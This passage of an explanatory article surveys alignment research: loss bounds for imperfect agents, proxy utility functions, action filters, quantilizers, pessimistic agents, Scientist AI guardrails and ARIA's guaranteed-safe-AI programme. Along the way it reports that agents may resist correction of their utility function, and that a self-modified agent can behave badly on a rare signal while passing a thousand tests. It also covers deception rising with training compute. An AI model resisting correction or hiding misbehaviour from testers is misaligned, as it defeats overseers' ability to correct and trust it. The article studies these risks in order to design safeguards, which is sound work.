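The figure for impatience matters because designers may be tempted to lower the discount factor to save computation. An agent with a factor of 0.98 prefers 35 perfect steps followed by worthless ones forever to 35 worthless steps followed by perfect ones forever. Under the correct factor of 0.99, the first plan is worth about 30 out of 100 and the second about 70. With a factor of 0.9, the agent would need to plan only about a tenth as far ahead, but it could lose up to 87 out of 100.

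Real agents have all four imperfections at once, and Tětek and colleagues proved that an agent's total loss is, on average, at most the sum of the four bounds. They also found that changing the agent's discount factor can sometimes improve this combined bound. A lower discount factor reduces the damage from wrong beliefs and a wrong utility function, but it makes the agent more impatient and allows its optimisation to deteriorate sooner.

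Each of Hibbard's approximations fits one of these categories. Sampling finitely many futures causes imperfect optimisation, cutting links between modules causes wrong beliefs, and mistakes in the modelled people's ratings cause a wrong utility function. An agent that uses sampling is therefore exposed to loss from imperfect optimisation, the only kind that can grow.

### How far to trust the worst case

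These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do so badly. Their proofs assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, that its utility function doesn't penalise such changes, and that no human operator can correct it. They also assume that the errors occur wherever they do the most harm. The agent that installs the faulty code has to happen to find code that fails at exactly the right time.

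Random errors can do less damage, but not always much less. In an example with random errors in the utility function, the expected loss is 0.5 instead of 2. In a similar example for beliefs, it is about 11 instead of 99.5. Tětek and colleagues give no corresponding result for imperfect optimisation, and they list a fully probabilistic analysis as future work. A sampling agent's errors are at least partly random, because it draws new futures for each decision. However, its errors about the changes it chooses to make to itself won't average to zero, because of the optimiser's curse.

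How much the growing loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people actually care 10,000 times less about what happens 917 steps from now, they lose only 0.01 by their own standards. If the designers chose the discount factor because planning further ahead takes too much computation, the later loss is real. Hibbard wants γ close to 1, so he can't easily dismiss that loss.

An ideal agent is guaranteed to preserve its utility function, and so it resists correction. The theorem removes that guarantee for imperfect agents, though it doesn't predict that they will drift. Human correction becomes more important because they may drift far enough to need it.

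### Features left out of the utility function

All these results measure losses by the correct utility function, but an agent may not have it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Every practical agent would be misaligned by that standard, so the important question is how much the difference reduces people's welfare.

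There may be no single correct function. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list the rules for combining ratings that satisfy some basic conditions, such as treating everyone equally and respecting unanimous preferences. If nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, no rule satisfies these conditions, by Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. If a gain of one unit means the same for everyone, only the sum satisfies them. If people can compare levels of satisfaction but not the size of gains, the rule has to be the minimum or the maximum. Hibbard's average therefore assumes that a rise of 0.1 in Ann's rating means the same as a rise of 0.1 in Bob's.

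Suppose a correct utility function does exist. If the agent's version is never wrong by more than 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 2 out of 100, which seems tolerable. But a utility function that leaves something out may not stay that close. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of error. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and more of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent keeps changing the world to increase a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes.

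In their example, a company runs a system that recommends content to users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Since well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, it might go through these stages:

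| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Later | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | **20.0** |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first, both the proxy and the true utility rise, so the designers would have good reason to think that the system works. After the middle stage, every further gain in the proxy lowers true utility. In this example, that happens because the system has shifted all its resources to the attributes that count towards its score, even though it makes no mistakes about the world.

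Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles down, it always leaves the omitted attributes at their lowest possible levels. The harm in the table is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Their main theorem concerns worlds where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It assumes that raising any attribute eventually becomes impossible or not worth what people must give up for it. Under that assumption, an agent optimizing any incomplete proxy will end up below any given level of true utility if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the assumption fails, the agent can go on raising at least one incomplete proxy without keeping true utility down.

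On Hibbard's scale from 0 to 1, utility can't fall without limit, but by the same reasoning it could fall close to 0. The theorem is weak as a prediction mainly because it assumes an agent that optimises indefinitely in a world where everything competes for the same resources. An agent that stops early, or finds a way to improve several attributes at once, may leave people better off than when it started.

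When the utility function is incomplete, reducing the agent's other errors can make the outcome worse. Improving its estimates would not help here, because a more accurate agent would reach the last row of the table sooner. People would be better off with an agent too imprecise to get past the middle row.

Hibbard's method is less exposed to omissions than a written list of goals, because the model people rate whole futures and can object to anything they notice. But someone who explores a future for a few minutes might miss polluted groundwater or a secret police force, and the agent would then have no reason to avoid either. Dividing the world model into modules could also cause omissions. If no module includes groundwater, the model people will never see its effects, and their ratings can't depend on it.

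### Correcting the utility function as it fails

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to stop the agent from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, because everything else stays the same. But the agent would have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed for it. Researchers have tried to achieve this by penalising large changes to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult to do reliably.

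The other remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the agent is wasteful, since it might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The only safe choice then is to switch it off at once. But if the agent moves slowly enough and gives up other attributes only when this frees resources for the proxy, people can guarantee steady improvement by choosing, for each new proxy, the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use.

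In the example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to choose at the start because both are scarce. Moving a small amount of resources to them adds about twice as much utility as it takes from diversity and well-being. By the middle row, the system has succeeded to the point where all four attributes bring the same return, so the proxy is no longer a good one and the designers should switch the system off or change its goal. Combining the two remedies would work even better. If people keep choosing the most and least valuable attributes as the proxy, and the agent leaves the others alone, the process approaches the best possible outcome.

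These guarantees assume that people know which attributes matter most at each moment, and that the agent lets them change its goal. The second assumption conflicts with the result about ideal agents, since a realistic agent resists changes to its utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise that the agent must not hinder these changes, but they assume in their model that it will cooperate.

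### Catastrophes within the tolerance

Even with the correct utility function, a small value loss doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the best policy gives a utility of 0.8 at every step. With γ = 0.99, that policy is worth 80. A catastrophe would permanently reduce utility to 0. If designers accept a loss of 10, or 10% of the range, the agent could take a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe and otherwise behave perfectly. Its expected loss would be 80/8 = 10, so it would still count as approximately aligned.

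The agent could also spread the risk out. A policy with a 1 in 700 chance of catastrophe at every step stays within the tolerance in every state it reaches, because the expected loss from that point on is never more than 10. After 485 steps, or 16 months if each step is a day, the chance that the catastrophe has happened is about one half.

A disaster is still possible when the average loss is much smaller. In an example from Tětek and colleagues, an agent's first observation is a rare signal with probability ε(1 − γ). The agent modifies itself to act well after the usual observation and as badly as possible after the rare one. (This description corrects two labels that they seem to have swapped.) With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the rare signal appears once in 10,000 runs on average, and the agent then loses 99 of a possible 100 units of utility. Its average loss is 0.0099, which is within its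 tolerance of 0.01. Someone who tested it a thousand times would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Lowering the tolerated loss helps, but it requires a much more accurate model. To reduce the largest acceptable gamble from 1 in 8 to 1 in 800, the designers would have to lower the tolerated loss from 10 to 0.1. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem, the limit on the model's relative entropy is proportional to the square of the tolerated loss, so it would fall from 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁵.

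A bound on value loss treats a 1 in 800 chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a small, certain reduction in everyone's comfort. People who fully accept the utility function should accept that equivalence too. Those who suspect that the function underrates catastrophes, or that the model underestimates their probability, have reason to limit that probability separately.

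## Choosing safely when the estimates are known to be wrong

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate tends to choose one it has overrated. Designers can give the agent a different rule, such as blocking actions that might be disastrous or limiting how hard it searches. Several such rules come with mathematical guarantees, but each guarantee holds only if the designers are right about something else.

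### Blocking destructive actions

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubted that anyone could build a model accurate enough for their aligned policy, so they also proposed a filter. Some other policy, perhaps one built on a language model, proposes actions. The filter blocks any that might lead to a destructive state, meaning one from which even the best policy could not achieve an expected total welfare of ω. It allows an action *a* in state *s* only if

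$$\hat Q(s,a) \ge \gamma\omega + U_{\max} + \alpha$$

Here *Q̂* is the estimated value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, *U*_max is the highest possible welfare in a single step, and α is a margin for error. The next step adds at most *U*_max to an action's true value, so an action whose true value is at least γω + *U*_max must leave a future worth at least ω. α is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, estimation errors don't cause a destructive action to be allowed.

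The proposing policy then picks among the allowed actions in the same proportions as before. If it would have chosen A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the filter blocks C, it chooses A two-thirds of the time. (Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula divides by the blocked share instead of the allowed share, apparently by mistake.) The guarantee holds whatever the proposing policy's goal.

Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1 at each step and γ is 0.9, so the largest possible total is 10. If the designers set ω to 5, an action needs an estimate of at least 5.5 + α. Since no true value exceeds 10, nothing can pass once α is above 4.5. One part of α comes from the world model. If *d* is the model's largest relative entropy from the truth, that part is

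$$\frac{2\sqrt{d/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2} = 200\sqrt{d/2}$$

which reaches 4.5 when *d* is only 0.001. The agent that overlooked the chemical plant's shared power supply had an error of 0.018. Its margin would be at least 19, so the filter would refuse every action, good or bad.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor model makes the filter useless in this way. They point out that society is probably not in a destructive state when the agent stops, which means only that some policy could still do well from there. If the agent was running a power grid, someone else would have to take over at once.

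The filter can tolerate a model error of 0.001 here because a floor of 5 is very low. It compares expected values, so even with a perfect model it would allow an action with a 45% chance of reducing welfare to 0 forever if welfare would otherwise be perfect, since that action is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. To block every action with more than a 1% chance of such a disaster, the designers would have to raise the floor ω to about 9.9. This leaves room for a margin of only 0.1, so the relative entropy would have to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷. The aligned policy's limit was 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for a loss of 10% and the same γ, so a filter strict enough to prevent unlikely disasters needs a model almost as accurate as the aligned policy's.

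### Quantilizers

The filter's designers need to know how wrong their model is. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. Her quantilizer needs a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the plans human staff would come up with. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

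A quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the trusted distribution, and draws one of those at random. If the trusted distribution gives action *a* a probability of *D*(*a*), the quantilizer's probability is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c* that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

or 1/*q* times the expected cost of the trusted distribution. The designers don't have to write down *c* or even think of it. The bound covers crashes, pollution and anything else the utility function leaves out.

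Suppose one human trading plan in a million would cause a crash. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan is at most 1 in 10,000, even if all of those plans rank in the top 1%. If a crash costs 10 million, the expected cost is 10 for a human plan and at most 1,000 for the quantilizer's. A maximiser always chooses the plan with the highest estimate, so if that plan would cause a crash, the crash is certain.

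The table shows how the choice of *q* affects the agent if estimated utilities follow a bell curve:

| *q* | Average estimated utility, in standard deviations above the mean | Largest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | certain |

The first steps down the table raise estimated utility a lot, and later steps raise it less for the same tenfold increase in risk. No other rule that limits every action to 1/*q* times its trusted probability can achieve higher estimated utility, because the quantilizer already gives the top actions as much probability as the limit allows. Picking the best of 100 random plans also stays within the limit for *q* = 0.01, but its estimated utility averages only 2.51.

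Quantilizers also help with the optimiser's curse. In the earlier example, where the model badly overrated one plan in 1,000, an agent that searched 10,000 plans chose one with a true value of −5. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would pick an overrated plan only a tenth of the time, and its plans would be worth 1.94 on average. But with *q* = 0.001, it would pick only overrated plans and also get −5. So designers need to keep *q* well above the share of plans that the model badly overrates, and they may not know that share.

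More fundamentally, the rule limits rare good plans as much as rare bad ones. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it at most once in 10,000 tries. Lowering *q* to one in a million would make the cure likely, but the bound would also allow a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain. The designers could instead start from a different trusted distribution, such as the plans of medical researchers, that makes cures more common without making disasters more common.

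The bound also weakens quickly over repeated decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 steps with *q* = 0.01, it can make a particular sequence of actions 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ times more likely than it was under the trusted distribution, so steps that are ordinary on their own can form a very unusual plan. The agent can avoid this by drawing a whole policy at once, but people would then need a trusted distribution over long policies, which is much harder to obtain than a record of single actions. A plan that is harmless when one trader tries it may also be harmful when thousands of copies of an AI system try it.

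### Pessimism over several models

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter approach the problem through the world model in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers many models and gives each a probability that depends on how well it has predicted so far. The agent collects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least β. It then judges every policy by whichever of these models gives it the lowest value, and chooses the policy that does best by that standard:

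$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here *M*_β is the set of models and *V* is the value of policy π if model ν is correct. A larger β adds models to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose the chemical plant's agent assigns 90% probability to the model in which the two safeguards fail independently and 10% to the model in which they share a power supply. Running the plant through an emergency gains 19 under the first model and loses 30 under the second. The average gain is 14.1, so an ordinary agent keeps the plant running. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 must consider both models. Its worst case is a loss of 30, so it shuts the plant down, which is the right decision. With β = 0.8, it would consider only the independent model and make the same mistake as before.

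A very pessimistic agent might never do anything, because some model in its set will predict disaster whatever it does. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand decisions to a mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe. When the mentor does something and no disaster follows, the models that predicted one lose probability, and the agent becomes willing to do the same thing. Cohen and Hutter proved that, given an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The agent also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, while asking for help less and less often.

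This guarantee doesn't require anyone to list the events they fear, but it protects only against events that haven't happened before. If the plant has already had an accident under its human operators, the guarantee doesn't rule out another. It also doesn't distinguish between unprecedented harm and unprecedented good, so a pessimistic agent may turn down a new treatment because one of its models predicts that it is poisonous. If no model in the class contains the shared power supply, the agent can't be pessimistic about it.

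### Bounding the chance of harm

A pessimistic agent is protected only while the true model stays in its set. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues bounded how far the true model's probability can fall. If an observer gives the true model probability *P*(*i**) before seeing any evidence and updates correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's probability never falls below δ*P*(*i**).

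The proof resembles the argument that limits a gambler's winnings. Someone who plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their starting money by 20. One divided by the true theory's probability behaves the same way, because new evidence never raises it on average. So the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

So an observer who keeps every theory with a probability above some α smaller than δ*P*(*i**) will probably never discard the true one. As long as the true theory is kept, the chance of harm from an action is no higher than the highest estimate among the kept theories. Suppose the shared-supply theory started at 10% and δ is 0.05, so the cut-off is just under 0.5%, and misleading evidence has since lowered the theory to 1%. Averaging over both theories puts the chance of an accident in an emergency at about 1 in 6,700, which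 is low enough to keep the plant running. But the shared-supply theory is still above the cut-off, so the observer uses its higher estimate of 1 in 200 and tells the agent to shut the plant down.

A looser bound doesn't require the observer to choose a set of theories. For each theory, the observer multiplies the theory's current probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then divides the largest product by δ*P*(*i**). In the example, this gives about 1 in 50, four times the cautious figure.

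Both bounds depend on *P*(*i**), the prior probability of the true theory, which is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true. If the observer weights theories by length as AIXI does, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The observer would then have to keep every theory with a probability above about 4 × 10⁻³². Among so many theories, at least one will probably predict disaster from almost any action, so an agent that obeyed the observer would do nothing, like the filter with a poor model.

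Evidence reduces this problem by eliminating theories that predict badly. But it can't eliminate a theory that fits everything seen so far and predicts an explosion the first time someone presses a certain button, because testing that prediction requires pressing the button.

### Scientist AI

These methods need probabilities for a vast number of theories, which no computer can calculate exactly. One of Bengio's larger projects is to train a neural network to approximate them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's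 proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

Proponents of Scientist AI claim that it becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power, and contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. They reason that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities given the data, and that more computing power brings the network closer to it. A reward-maximising agent, however, also gets better at exploiting errors in the reward as computing power increases.

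Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal argument for the part of the system that makes predictions. Its design has two main features. First, before training, a separate process marks most text as something a person said, so the predictor can learn from "a website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat" without treating the claim as true. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and the predictor must estimate its probability. Second, training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, although it may predict those effects.

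The predictor can answer a question directly or by sampling. When it samples, another network proposes statements that bear on the answer, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over a small set of them. This is Monte Carlo estimation with samples that people can read and inspect.

Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a particular harm by more than a set amount even behind its guardrail. They group predictors by their score on the training objective. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group, then at every point in training

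$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

The bound has the same form as a quantilizer's, with *C* in place of 1/*q*. Designers choose *q*, but they would have to establish *C* by argument or experiment.

The argument that *R* is tiny is that many errors would have to occur together for a harmful plan to work. Suppose a plan works only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 40 separate questions, and a flawed predictor does so on each question half the time. If the errors are independent, about one flawed predictor in a trillion makes all 40. But if a single mistaken belief causes all 40 errors, the share could be as high as one half. Neural networks apply what they learn on one question to similar questions, so their errors are often linked.

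Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns stay rare whatever causes them, and that nothing in training favours them because it never rewards their consequences. This argument is a good reason to expect less deliberate deception than in a system that developers train for results, but it is weaker evidence that *R* is astronomically small. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations.

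The claim that more computing brings safety also needs qualifying, because the network approaches the best probabilities for a fixed set of data, and those can differ from the truth. If the data contain no sign that the plant's safeguards share a power supply, an exact calculation may still give that theory a probability of 1% and let the agent keep the plant running. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant dangers. The theorems also don't cover honest mistakes, human misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or groups of predictors that interact.

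LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to develop the system. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is less guarded, concluding that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but a guardrail that withholds answers when it is uncertain makes the whole system less useful, and a more cautious guardrail withholds more answers.

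The design is still incomplete. Bengio and colleagues specify what the text-labeling process must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They also want to train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which would require a lot of computing. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026.

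### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described guaranteed safe AI, an approach that requires proofs where Scientist AI offers probabilities. People first agree on a world model and a safety specification, such as a limit on the probability of some harm. An AI system may then act only if it supplies a proof that its actions will meet the specification in that model. A small, simple program checks the proof, so the overseers don't need to trust the AI system, even if it is far more capable than they are.

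For example, suppose an AI system controls the water level in a tank that overflows at level 100. Under the world model, the level rises by one each hour with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3. The controller supplies the function

$$B(x) = 2^{\,x-100}$$

where *x* is the level. *B* equals 1 at the overflow level, and its average value an hour later is (1/3) × 2*B* + (2/3) × *B*/2, which is exactly *B*. So *B* behaves like the money of a gambler who plays fair games, and the chance that it reaches 1 before the tank drains is at most its present value. From level 80, that is 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million. The checker only has to do the averaging once for each of the 99 levels in between. Estimating the same probability by simulation would take many millions of runs.

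Finding such a function, known as a certificate, is much harder than checking it, and researchers now train neural networks to find certificates for complicated systems. But a certificate only proves something about the model, and the proof stays valid even if the model is wrong about the real system. The chance of overflow from level 80 is about 1 in 3,300 if the level rises with probability 0.4, as the model assumes, but 80% if it actually rises half the time.

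Designers can reduce this risk by specifying a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. A certificate that covers every value from 1/3 to 0.4 for the probability of rising can give a bound of only 1 in 3,300, but that bound holds if the true probability is anywhere in the range. As with the pessimistic agent, the designers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for protection, and they lose that protection if the truth lies outside the set they considered.

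The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple started the programme in 2024, and Nora Ammann took over as director in 2026. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, sets out a common mathematical language for building world models from parts. The parts could include software, machinery, random events and neural networks, each of which engineers now describe in a different notation. People and AI systems could then combine the parts and check proofs about the result.

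Composing proofs this way handles missing links more safely than an ordinary factored model does. If engineers prove that the chemical plant's valve and pump each fail in at most 1% of emergencies, a sound checker will establish only that both fail together in at most 1%. To get the agent's figure of 1 in 10,000, someone must add the assumption that the failures are independent. That assumption then appears in the model, where a reviewer who knows enough about the plant can challenge it.

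Ammann recognises that as machines take over the proofs, safety depends more on whether the specifications and assumptions that people supply are right. The programme therefore funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare a running system's observations with its model. Monitoring would soon reveal that the tank fills too often, but it would reveal the shared power supply only when the power failed.

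ARIA has narrowed its ambitions since 2024. It originally hoped to show that AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only with such guarantees. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity, and Ammann now considers timely international agreement on such guarantees less likely.

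ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that by late 2026 the agency had committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are correct. One team from an earlier round interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains. The general toolkit is still under development, and the programme ends in 2027.

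Earlier work shows that proofs can protect real software. In a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. But the effort of writing such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI will reduce that effort.

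Software is also the easiest case for a proof, because code specifies almost exactly what a program will do. Nobody has a comparable description of an economy or of the people in Hibbard's model. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can produce proofs at scale, but would provide little evidence that anyone can build a world model of society accurate enough for such proofs to protect people.
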